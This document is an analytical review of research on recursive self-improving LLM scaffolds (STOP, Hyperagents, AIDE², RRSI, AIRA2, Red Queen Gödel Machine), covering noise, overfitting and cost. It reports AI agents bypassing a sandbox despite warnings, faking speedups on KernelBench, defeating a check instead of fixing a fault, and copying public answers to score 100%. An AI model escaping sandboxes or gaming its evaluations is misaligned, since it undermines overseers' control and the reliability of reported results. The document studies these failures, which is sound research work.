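The evolved improver gained 39 points on average and the seed improver gained 18, so STOP passes the swap test. But the seed was a weak baseline. It was deliberately simple, and many programmers would have thought of building on the best attempt so far. Zelikman and colleagues also chose one of their better improvers for the comparison, and about half of its extra gain came from 3-SAT alone. They say they don't believe STOP's scaffolds are better than those experts build by hand. The table also doesn't show whether the evolved improver was better at improving improvers, which the next round would have needed.

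With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the same loop made the average improver worse. Only 3 of 25 runs produced an improver at least 3% better than the seed. GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable, but it implemented them too simply or incorrectly. It had started ahead of GPT-4, at 65% against 61%, mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time.

Some of its failures came from a difference in program length. GPT-3.5 might propose an improver that randomly replaces text, with a small chance of changing each line. If that chance is 2%, a 10-line solution stays unchanged 82% of the time, but a 50-line improver only 36% of the time. Such a method can seem harmless on the practice task but break the improver when it edits its own code.

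The loop could also get stuck. If most changes did harm, an improver that returned its input unchanged would score best. When applied to itself, it would return itself, so nothing would change in later rounds. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so it can't revert to an older version. Performance declined more gradually with Mixtral, an open model, than with GPT-3.5, partly because many of Mixtral's changes were trivial, such as better documentation.

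An improver that can rewrite itself can also rewrite its restrictions. The seed's code ran new programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. In 10,000 rewrites, GPT-4 produced code that seemed to bypass the sandbox 0.42% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 0.12% of the time. Adding a warning to the seed's code not to change the sandbox setting did not lower these rates, which were then 0.46% and 0.17%. The model's comments usually gave efficiency as the reason. In another case, an improver returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, and the scoring code calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%.

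### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues at Meta and several universities, lets the improver edit far more. Each hyperagent is one Python program containing a task agent and a modifier, called the meta agent, that can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

Both parts start out simple. The task agent makes one model call and returns the answer. The modifier has a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of past results and the number of rounds left.

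The search keeps an archive and picks parents much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but each parent's own modifier both decides what to change and makes the edits. The search never scores the modifier directly, so a better modifier can spread only through descendants that do well on the tasks.

The median score across five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark of programming exercises. This 18-point gain is about the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 16 or 17 points with the same models and number of rounds. Making the whole improver editable brought no clear advantage in coding, where an agent that gets better at the task already gets better at making edits.

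Zhang and colleagues expected the advantage to appear where the task and the editing call for different skills. They ran a joint search on two such tasks for 100 rounds. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that tells a simulated four-legged robot how well it is doing during training. These are median scores on held-out tasks:

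| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Full system | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| Original modifier makes every change | 0% | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, built for coding | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Existing fixed solution | 63.0% | 0.348 |

The robot result is a good test of general skill. During the search, the agent had to get the robot to walk forward, but the final test asked for a formula that would raise its body as high as possible. Agents from the full system almost always found the best answer, which is to make the robot jump, while those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often only made it stand tall.

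The rise from 0% to 71% in paper review is less impressive than it looks. The starting agent scored zero because the scoring program couldn't read the format of its answers. With the right format, random guessing would score 50%. The existing solution, a reviewing agent from an automated-research project called AI Scientist-v2, scored 63%, which is within the new result's uncertainty range of 59% to 75%.

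The effect of recursion is best judged against the original modifier, which made changes for 100 rounds and left the median paper-review score at zero. Self-editing clearly helped, but the original modifier had only one vague line of instructions, and any agent that failed a short trial in either subject got zero on the remaining tasks in both. When people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instructions to the two subjects, it scored 59% and 0.348. The full system's lead over this version was not statistically significant, so self-editing did about as well here as some sensible human engineering.

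### Testing the modifier in a new subject

The scores above mix the quality of the modifier with everything else that happened during a run. To measure the modifier separately, Zhang and colleagues define a quantity called improvement@k, or imp@k. A frozen modifier gets a starting task agent $A$ and makes up to $k$ new agents from it and its descendants. Then

$$\mathrm{imp@}k=r(A^{*})-r(A)$$

where $r$ is the score on held-out tasks and $A^{*}$ is the new agent that did best on a separate validation set. This is the gain in the swap test, with the budget counted in new agents.

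They set $k$ to 50 and chose a subject that none of the modifiers had worked on, which was grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. The evolved modifiers came from the earlier runs on paper review and robots:

| Modifier | Starting task agent | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
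| Original | Evolved | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Evolved | Original | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

From the same starting agent, the evolved modifier gained 62 points and the original modifier gained none. This is the closest result covered here to the swap test, which the evolved modifier passes easily. The evolved task agent made little difference, so a head start doesn't explain the result.

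It is hard to say how much better the evolved modifier is, because the starting agent again scored zero for giving answers in an unreadable form. A modifier will gain dozens of points at once if it checks whether the answers are readable, and nothing otherwise. A starting agent that already worked would have made the test more informative. Allowing each modifier fifty new agents may also not equalize spending, since a modifier that reads and records more could cost more to run.

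Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gains in the new subject when used as modifiers. They had evolved on the same two tasks and scored nearly as well on them, but their changes were guided by advice that people had written specifically for those tasks. Good task scores therefore don't guarantee that an agent is good at making improvements, so the two should be tested separately.

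The evolved modifiers had added ways to learn from their own history. One addition was a performance tracker that stored every version's score and calculated whether recent versions were better than older ones. Another was a lasting memory. In one run, the notes in this memory recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer, at 63%, but rejected too many good papers, while version 64 was better balanced at 61%. The notes included a plan to combine the two. They also recorded that a later correction had gone too far, leaving an agent that accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time.

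These changes do improve the improver, but they resemble features that people now build in from the start. Meta-Harness, for example, gives its designer every earlier scaffold, with its scores and logs, from the first round. Starting to keep records is also a one-time improvement. So far, the evolved modifiers seem to be bare improvers catching up with good ones, much as the bare coding agents caught up with good scaffolds.

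Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gains carry over into later runs. They let the evolved hyperagents and the original each improve themselves on the grading task for 200 rounds. The evolved ones reached 64.0% and the original 61.0%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Given enough rounds, the original had built an improver good enough to almost catch up. The evolved hyperagents had already reached 63% after 50 rounds with their modifiers frozen, so another 150 rounds, with the modifiers free to improve, added about one point.

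The paper suggests that higher scores are harder to raise, which is probably true here. A hand-built grader called ProofAutoGrader scores 67% on the same test. An evolved modifier that started from that grader raised the score to 70% in 200 rounds. On the full benchmark, which gives a more accurate estimate, the score rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues write that their results suggest self-improvements can build up across runs, but that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

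### AIDE²

On July 14, 2026, the startup Weco AI published what it called the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. According to *AIDE²* (2026), an account by Noqta, a consultancy that builds AI agents, the system has two nested loops. The inner agent does practical research, such as writing and refining machine-learning code to get a better score. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, including its prompts and search method, and tests the result.

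The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which allowed many more attempts for the same money. The loop ran for 100 steps over eight days. It kept a change only if the new agent beat the best one so far, and it rejected about 90% of changes. That left seven successive improvements, the strongest of which were AIDE47 and AIDE85.

Both versions beat the agent that Weco's engineers had tuned for two years, on three benchmarks that the loop had never used, covering machine-learning engineering, competitive programming and weather forecasting. Every agent had a fixed dollar budget, so a version couldn't win by spending more. On the machine-learning benchmark, AIDE47 gained 0.053 and AIDE85 gained 0.042, and Noqta reports that chance would rarely produce gains of that size. The later version's gain was no larger than the earlier one's, although the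 search had kept selecting agents that it rated as better.

AIDE85 divided its effort in a new way. It treated each first draft and all its revisions as a single option, kept improving the best one, and branched off when progress stalled. It also cut its prompts to a sixteenth of their former length and used the savings to make more attempts. The loop tried several better-known search methods, including the tree search that AFlow uses, but dropped them because they did worse on the same budget.

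The loop also made the inner agent cheat less. On KernelBench, an agent writes fast code for graphics processors and can fake a speedup instead of achieving one. The rate of this reward hacking was 63% for the starting agent, 42% for the human-tuned agent and 34% for AIDE85. The outer agent added instructions against overfitting, checks on the output and a filter for implausible scores, although nobody had told it to address cheating.

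The likely cause is that Weco selected agents by a private score they never saw, although the inner agent could see a public score while it worked. An agent gained nothing by tricking the public test, so versions that cheated less tended to survive. KernelBench was not part of the search, so the drop there is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new tasks. A rate of 34% is still very high for anyone who wants to rely on the results.

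Noqta's conclusion that the loop improves scaffolds about a hundred times faster than people do takes the comparison between eight days and two years too literally. The eight days exclude the work of building the outer loop, choosing its tasks and setting up the hidden scores. The models helping the engineers were also weaker for most of the two years. The engineers were maintaining a product, whereas AIDE85's code is complicated, contains parts that do nothing, and is harder for people to maintain.

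Weco has a commercial interest in the result. Its product uses the same AIDE method to keep rewriting a customer's code to improve a chosen metric, according to Weco's *Overview*. AI Engineer, a site for software developers, reports that the company raised \$8 million in seed funding in 2025. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, by the technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), notes that the result comes from Weco's own report and has not yet been sufficiently replicated by independent teams. The hidden scores and fixed budgets are good safeguards against an agent gaming its tests, but they can't replace a second team repeating the experiment.

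### Weco's levels and the missing second one

During the 100 steps, the outer agent never changed. In the report's notation, the run had the form $s_{t+1}=I(s_t)$, like the searches with a separate designer, even though both agents did research on code. What makes AIDE² relevant to recursion is a separate trial in which Weco put AIDE47 in the outer agent's place. That is a swap test, and Weco's scale for recursive self-improvement depends on its outcome:

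| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| 0 | An AI can run the loop, but people improve the system faster by hand |
| 1, "Net Positive" | The system improves itself more efficiently than people can by hand |
| 2, "Ignition" | Each new version is a better improver than the last on the same budget |
| 3 | Progress keeps speeding up on the same budget |

A summary by icompaas lists four conditions for Level 1: a fair comparison with people, improvement that continues over many steps, improvement that holds across benchmarks, and fixed budgets. Weco claims to have met these conditions. If its report is accurate, the claim is reasonable, apart from the doubts about how fairly eight days can be compared with two years.

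Weco's researchers don't claim Level 2. AIDE47 converged after about 20 steps as the outer agent, compared with about 40 for the original, but its final agents were not significantly better. At the main run's pace, 20 fewer steps would save a little over a day and a half. The researchers also acknowledge that noise builds up when one loop runs inside another, so a modest difference in the final result would have been hard to detect.

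Weco held itself to a stricter standard than its own definition of Level 2, which requires a better improver on the same budget. AIDE47 may well have been better than its baseline on a budget of 20 steps, but the two would have been about even on a budget of 100. Similarly, the hyperagents were far ahead after 50 rounds and barely ahead after 200, although in the longer test the original could also improve its own modifier. In both systems, the evolved improver reached roughly the same result sooner.

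If the two improvers tie on a large budget, the evolved one may only be quicker at finding the same ideas. Or both may have reached the highest score that the base model can manage in any scaffold, in which case even a far better improver could not raise it. Distinguishing these explanations would require a swap test on tasks where a better scaffold is known to exist but neither improver has found it yet.

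## Noise, overfitting and gaming in the score

A loop keeps whatever its evaluator scores highly, even if the system has not improved at its work. Suppose the online shop's search ends with a bug-fixer that passed more tests than any other. It may have had a lucky run (selection luck). It may suit the 50 bugs on the list but do no better than the others on the next 50 (overfitting). Or it may have found a way to pass the tests without fixing anything (reward hacking). A precaution against one of these problems may do nothing about the other two.

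### The best of forty equal scaffolds

Imagine that the shop tests 40 scaffolds and that each of them truly solves 60% of bugs, so none is better than the rest. Each makes one attempt at each of 50 bugs. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}}\approx 0.069$$

or about 7 points. Most of the scaffolds will score between 53% and 67%, but the search picks the highest. The highest of 40 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.16 standard errors above the mean, which here is 15 points. The winner will therefore score about 75%, and a chart of the best score so far will climb by 15 points although nothing has improved.

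Testing the winner on 50 new bugs removes this bias. Its luck doesn't carry over, so its expected score falls back to 60%. The new score still has a standard error of 7 points, so a single test could easily show 55% or 65%. For a true gain of 5 points to equal two standard errors, the shop would have to test the old and new scaffolds on about 770 bugs each. Using the same bugs for both would cancel some of the noise and reduce that number.

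Repeated runs shrink the bias without removing it:

| Attempts per bug | Standard error | Winner's apparent gain | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 points | 15.0 points | 2,000 |
| 4 | 3.5 points | 7.5 points | 8,000 |
| 16 | 1.7 points | 3.7 points | 32,000 |

The table assumes that every attempt at every bug has a 60% chance of success. If a scaffold instead solves the same 30 bugs every time, rerunning them adds no information, and only new bugs can show how good it is. Retesting only a few finalists usually takes less compute. Testing the best five on 200 new bugs takes 1,000 rollouts and leaves an apparent gain of only about 4 points, which a final fresh test of the winner would remove.

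Real candidates do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement, when the search selects on fresh tasks, as

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured gains, $\kappa_K$ is the 2.16 from the example with 40 candidates, and $h^2$ is the share of the variation in measured gains that reflects real differences. If the scaffolds' true success rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the 7 points of noise would widen the measured spread to about 8.5, and $h^2$ would be about 0.34. The winner would look 18 points better than the average candidate. About 6 of those points would be real and 12 would be luck.

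The bias is worse when most edits do harm, because a harmful edit survives only if noise makes it look helpful. In the paper's example, an edit lowers the true score by 5 points, and the measurement error is also 5 points. Such an edit still appears to help about 16% of the time, and when it does, the apparent gain averages 2.6 points. A loop that tries 20 such edits and keeps every apparent improvement will accept about three of them.

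A lucky score can also block real progress. Once the shop has recorded a score of 75% for a scaffold that truly solves 60% of bugs, a new scaffold that truly solves 70% will beat that score only about one time in five. Selection luck could also explain Lee and colleagues' small lead on TerminalBench-2.

### Fitting the tasks, or the benchmark

Held-out tasks are the usual precaution against overfitting. *HarnessCompass* (2026) searches on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and uses the other 450 only for evaluation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* points out that without such a split, a gain may come either from a reusable scaffold or from solutions the search found for the test tasks themselves.

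Tasks from one benchmark still resemble each other, and the same evaluator grades them all. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tested how much this matters. They compared four existing methods, including Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering. They evolved scaffolds on 120 legal tasks, then tried them on 40 other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of other professional work. Claude Opus 4.8 did the tasks and proposed the changes.

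All four methods raised the score on the search tasks and gained about 2 points on the new legal tasks, so by the usual standard none had overfitted. On the other three benchmarks, Meta-Harness gained 0.9 points on average, another method gained nothing, and the remaining two did worse than the starting scaffold. Meta-Harness had added a 730-word procedure that restated the legal benchmark's grading scheme. Another method had accumulated about 8,500 words of procedures, some of which applied only to marked-up versions of existing documents.

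A law firm might be happy with either scaffold. The specialization becomes a problem only when someone takes the higher score to mean that the agent has improved in general. VeRO's designs had a similar weakness, as they often failed to help a different model.

Xia and colleagues' own method, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, tries to prevent this specialization. Regularization penalizes complexity during training so that a system can't fit every quirk of its data. Here it consists of several limits on the search.

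The edit budget limits how many separate changes one candidate may contain. In round $t$ of $T$, the limit is

$$b_t=b_{\min}+(b_{\max}-b_{\min})\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

rounded to a whole number. In the coding runs, it falls from four changes to one over 20 rounds. Early candidates can therefore combine ideas, while a late candidate changes one thing, which makes it clear what caused any difference in the score.

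A critic, which also runs on Claude Opus 4.8, reads each candidate's code before testing. It rejects code that contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. Rejecting them early also keeps inflated scores out of the records that guide later proposals.

The pruner lists the parts of the scaffold that have produced no measured gain in the last four or five rounds, and the proposer has instructions to remove them. Without the pruner, a part that was added by luck could stay forever.

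Before the search, Xia and colleagues also tested the unchanged scaffold repeatedly to see how far its score moved by chance. For coding, it moved by 3 successes in 178 attempts, or 1.7 points. Under their rule, only gains larger than this can justify using more tokens. In the first round, two candidates added similar reminders to check the work before finishing. The loop kept the one that gained 3.9 points and dropped the one that gained 1.7 points and used 26% more tokens.

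These are the results of switching the limits on and off in the legal experiment. The scores are percentages, and "other benchmarks" is the average of the three:

| Version | Search tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| No limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
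| Limits on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| All limits | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The version with the smallest gain on the search tasks did best everywhere else. It accepted four of 32 candidate edits. It used 36% fewer tokens than the version without limits (30% according to the paper's summary). But it still used 55% more than the starting scaffold, so some of its gain probably comes from doing more work on each task.

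In coding, gains were still much larger on the search tasks than on other tasks. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the scaffold raised the TerminalBench 2.1 score by 14.1 points, from 64.6% to 78.7%, but raised the SWE-bench Verified score by only 2.2 points. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points. Across the five benchmarks outside the search, the gains with Claude ranged from 1.8 to 4.7 points. Part of the difference arose because both models already scored above 75% on SWE-bench Verified and had less room to improve there.

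I would trust these small gains more than most of the larger ones, because Xia and colleagues ran every search twice. The average on the three professional benchmarks was 43.6% the first time and 43.7% the second. I'm less sure that every limit matters. In the coding run, the critic rejected only one of 38 candidates outright, for a mislabeled edit rather than for leaking benchmark details.

### Keeping the measurement still

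In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) argue that much of what earlier work called overfitting was noise. Their agent, built at Meta, enters past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. It searches over programs that solve a competition and doesn't change its own scaffold, but it faces the same problem of choosing a winner by score.

Earlier agents of this kind usually measured their own progress. Each program could divide the data differently, so some might get easier validation examples than others, and a bug in the scoring code could produce a perfect score. As a result, the validation score that guides the search diverged from the test score that decides the competition. In an earlier system, choosing the final program by its test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nobody can choose that way in a real competition,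 but the difference shows how often choosing by validation score led to the wrong program.

AIRA2 replaces this with what Hambardzumyan and colleagues call hidden consistent evaluation:

1. Divide the labeled data once, and use the same division for every program. The agent may train on 80% of it.
2. Score each program on another 10%. A separate process does the scoring, and the agent sees only the result, never the correct answers.
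3. When the search is over, use the last 10% to choose the final program.

With this protocol, the agent placed ahead of about 72% of the human competitors on average after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours. Without it, the figures were 57% and 56%, so two more days of searching did not help. A small gap between validation and test remained. Choosing by test score would have improved the agent's position by about 4 percentage points.

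To separate noise from overfitting, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also chose the final program by its score on the data that had guided the search. Test results kept improving over time and were nearly as good as when the program was chosen using the unused 10%. They should have got worse if the search had been fitting the quirks of the data that guided it. This is good evidence against serious overfitting in these runs, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from steady measurements, because the protocol also stopped agents from reporting their own scores, which removed any mistakes in those reports.

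This is compatible with the results of Xia and colleagues, who found plenty of overfitting when they changed the kind of work. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not test such a change. In both studies, gains mostly carried over to new examples of the same kind. The hidden data in AIRA2 came from the same competition as the search data, and the 40 new legal tasks came from the same benchmark as the other 120.

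### Passing the test without doing the task

Testing on new bugs can expose a lucky or overfitted scaffold. It may not expose reward hacking, because a trick that fools the evaluator on one task will often fool it on the next. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) similarly shows that, for decisions made with predictive models, using separate data to choose and evaluate a policy removes the bias that comes from luck, but not the bias of a systematically wrong model. If the shop's AI judge scores confident explanations too highly, it will also do so on a fresh list of bugs.

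In one experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, an agent defeated a check instead of fixing the fault it detected. Such behavior was more common when agents could see the checking code. Hiding the scores also seems to have reduced cheating in AIDE².

Hiding the answers works only if the agent can't find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. They then read the code behind those results and found problems with five of them. In the worst case, the agent had obtained the correct answers from a public source and scored 100%, where the previous best was 78%. Other cases were less clear, such as one where the agent used a ready-made model that had probably been trained on the test questions. The scores alone couldn't have revealed these problems, because the cheating runs looked like the best ones.

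### Letting the evaluator change too

Even an agent that does not game its evaluator can improve until the evaluator's scores are no longer informative. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned to write research papers for an AI reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so its verdicts could no longer be used to tell a better writer from a worse one. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge account of the work from July 2026, Iacob calls the test a ceiling that the agent cannot climb past.

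The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Biologists use it for species that must keep adapting because their rivals do. In the Cambridge system, the evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge:

1. Freeze one evaluator and use it to score every agent for a time.
2. Meanwhile, let the search edit evaluators as well, and test them on cases that people have already decided, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
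3. At a checkpoint, replace the frozen evaluator if another one has done better on those cases.
4. Erase every score that depended on the old evaluator, but keep the agents. Score them again if the search returns to them.

The third step needs protection against selecting a candidate that scored well by luck. Iacob and colleagues compare cautious estimates instead of raw success rates. Under their statistical model, the true rate has a 95% chance of exceeding this estimate. A reviewer that was right on 8 of 10 papers gets an estimate of about 53%, while one that was right on 75 of 100 gets about 67%. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw score because a high score on only ten papers could easily be luck.

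This protection has limits. Iacob and colleagues show that if every estimate is within $\eta$ of the truth, the new evaluator's true quality $Q$ satisfies

$$Q(e_{\text{new}})\ge Q(e_{\text{old}})-2\eta$$

so with estimates accurate to 5 points, a replacement could still be up to 10 points worse than the evaluator it replaced.

In paper writing, the search also tested new reviewers on papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and gave them credit for rejecting those papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers by writers evolved this way, compared with 21.8% for writers evolved under a fixed reviewer at about the same cost. The average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel, since one accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%.

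Another result is hard to interpret because no person read the AI-written papers. The reviewer that evolved under a fixed standard accepted them 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones, while the new reviewer accepted about 30% of each. Iacob and colleagues count this as removing a bias, which would be right if the AI papers were as good as the human ones. If they were worse, the new reviewer would still be too generous to them. It was also less accurate on human papers (80% against 88%) and accepted only 32% of a set in which people had accepted half.

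The coding result is weaker evidence for changing evaluators than it first appears. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the system scored 82.1% on 28 held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search that used only the fixed tests, a difference of two tasks. The system's search also found the winning agent before it had a useful code reviewer. Every reviewer up to that point accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so they can hardly have guided the search toward better code.

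Changing the evaluator also makes progress harder to measure. If one reviewer accepts 80% of the papers from an early writer, and a stricter one later accepts 60% from that writer's descendant, we can't tell from the two rates whether the descendant is better or worse. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this, and for writing papers and proofs they name only the best agent of each period. The coding agent and the reviewers don't have this problem, because they can be compared on fixed tests or past human decisions.

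Fixed outside judges score agents from different periods so that the agents can be compared. On proofs, these scores show little progress. The best evolved agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for an existing agent built by people, but the panel included a grader that had evolved alongside the evolved agent. Without that grader, the evolved agent scored 4.03 and the human-built one 4.08. Fixed judges make the comparison possible, but they also bring back the limit that the method was meant to remove.

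One of their experiments avoids this conflict by changing only the search tasks, not the final test. It uses the robot task from *Hyperagents*, in which the robot must walk during the search and jump in the final test, and gradually adds larger obstacles to the walking task. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. Five runs are few, but the final scores are all on the same scale.

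## What a run costs and what else the money buys

Testing each scaffold more times makes a search more reliable, but every extra attempt costs money. A search can cost far less than training a model and still be a poor use of money if the same amount would achieve more when spent on asking the model each question several times, trying scaffolds at random, or training the weights a little further.

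### The parts of the bill

Nearly all of a search's bill is for model calls. If the search tests $K$ candidates on $N$ tasks, with $R$ attempts at each task, then

$$\text{cost}=K\times N\times R\times p+D$$

where $p$ is the average price of a rollout and $D$ is the cost of the proposer's own calls. Companies charge by the token, with a higher price for text the model writes than for text it reads. They give a large discount on cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier call.

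*SelfSearch* (2026) gives prices per million tokens for two inexpensive current models. GPT-5.6 Luna costs \$0.20 for new input, \$0.02 for cached input and \$1.20 for output. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs \$0.15, \$0.003 and \$0.60. Suppose the online shop uses Luna for two searches, one for a prompt that sorts emails and one for better bug-fixing code. The token counts here are invented but plausible:

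| | Prompt search | Agent-code search |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates and tasks | 40 prompts, 100 emails | 40 scaffolds, 50 bugs |
| Rollouts | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| New input per rollout | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Cached input per rollout | none | 1.9 million tokens |
| Output per rollout | 200 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
| Price of a rollout | \$0.00044 | \$0.082 |
| All rollouts | \$1.76 | \$164 |
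| Proposer | \$0.18 | \$16 |
| Total | about \$2 | about \$180 |

A bug repair uses so much input because it takes about 40 calls, and each call resends the whole conversation. Without the discount for cached text, the 2,000 repairs would cost about \$850. Four attempts at each bug instead of one would raise the total from \$180 to about \$670.

Published costs are often estimates. *AgentDiscover* (2026), for example, calculates its cost from the tokens in its agents' logs at list prices, because the actual runs used subscriptions.

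### Reported costs

Stronger models and longer tasks make rollouts much more expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing a Darwin Gödel Machine agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost \$350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or nearly \$6 per task. Sixty Polyglot exercises cost \$5 with o3-mini, or about 8 cents each. At the SWE-bench price, the shop's 2,000 repairs would cost about \$12,000.

The whole SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about \$22,000, most of it for testing. Testing 80 new agents on 10 tasks each comes to about \$4,700. About half of them could still edit code and were tested on 50 more tasks, which adds about \$12,000. The remaining \$5,000 or so would cover the self-editing and testing the leading agents on 140 more tasks, at about \$800 per agent. Testing every agent on all 200 tasks would have cost about \$93,000.

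Predicting scores instead of measuring them also saves money. *AgentSquare* (2024) reports that testing one simple GPT-4o agent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, cost around \$60. Its search therefore uses a model to predict each new agent's score, so it can skip the unpromising ones.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) puts the cost of a 30-round ADAS run at \$300, for about 50 tested scaffolds. By comparison, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of around \$50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4.

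| Run | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| The shop's prompt search, at 2026 prices | \$2 |
| AFlow, 20 rounds | \$44 |
| ADAS, 30 rounds | \$300 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed editor, 80 iterations | \$10,000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 80 iterations | \$22,000 |
| Training GPT-4 | \$50 million |

On these figures, training GPT-4 cost as much as about 2,300 runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer frontier models have probably cost more to train.

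The comparison makes search look like better value than it is, though. Every search uses a model that someone else paid to train, and it usually improves only one kind of work, while training improves many at once. The cost of the search also excludes the wages of the people who built the loop and wrote the tests.

### Simple methods on the same budget

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether elaborate searches beat simple ones when both have the same budget. They studied code evolution, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a program and tests decide which versions to build on. Scaffold search is one use of it. They compared existing systems with two methods that each fit in a single Python file:

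- Random sampling gives the model the same request over and over and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling writes programs in batches. Each new batch starts from a few programs picked at random from those in the last batch that ran without crashing, whatever their scores.

The first comparison used nine mathematics problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each method had a budget of \$20 per problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a much more complicated system, on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these results suggest a rough tie more than a win for the simple methods. The simple methods were also faster, taking 1 to 3 hours per problem compared with about 10, because they can write many programs at once.

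How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On one of the nine problems, automated search had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem to let the search consider more functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same \$20 budget.

Building on earlier attempts helped more on the Kaggle competitions. With 24 hours for each of ten competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, an agent built for this work, on six. Random sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two. Programs almost never ran correctly at first, so both sampling methods also needed a step in which the model debugged its own code. Feedback and earlier attempts seem useful on such tasks, but a simple way of using them did about as well as a complicated one.

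### Asking again instead of searching

The most important result for scaffolds comes from AIME, a mathematics competition. Gideoni and colleagues used ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and random sampling to design scaffolds for GPT-4.1 nano that could make at most ten model calls per question. They selected the best scaffolds on the 2024 problems and tested them on the 2025 problems.

All three winners did worse than majority voting, which asks the model the same question 5 or 10 times and takes the most common answer. Their scores fell by more than 10 points between the two years, while voting's fell by about 5. Selection luck explains much of this. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the best fifth of the randomly sampled scaffolds before choosing one, they found a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners and did about as well as majority voting with 10 answers.

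Testing one scaffold in this kind of search typically costs \$1 to \$10, so testing 50 costs \$50 to \$500. Voting gave the same result without any search, so it should be the standard comparison for any scaffold that makes many calls per question.

Voting works only if correct answers match. Ten patches for the discount bug might all be different, so the shop would need tests or a judge to choose among them. More attempts also won't help an agent that can't open the file containing the bug. A better scaffold can add the tests, judge or file access that repeated sampling doesn't provide.

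### Do designers learn from earlier designs?

The ADAS designer reads every earlier design before it writes the next one. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* reports an experiment on whether that history helps. GPT-4o designed 30 agents per run, and GPT-3.5 ran them on four benchmarks. The runs differed only in which designs the designer could see:

| Designs shown to the designer | Average held-out score |
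|---|---|
| No search (best of the seven starting agents) | 49.0 |
| All designs so far | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting agents | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 55.2 |

Showing the full history of designs gave worse results than showing none. Showing only the best designs avoided this drop, but did no better on held-out tasks than showing none. Much of the full history's shortfall came from a set of multilingual arithmetic problems, where the score was 41.2 with the full history and 51.8 without it. Each figure averages only three runs, and individual scores varied by several points, so the last two rows are effectively tied.

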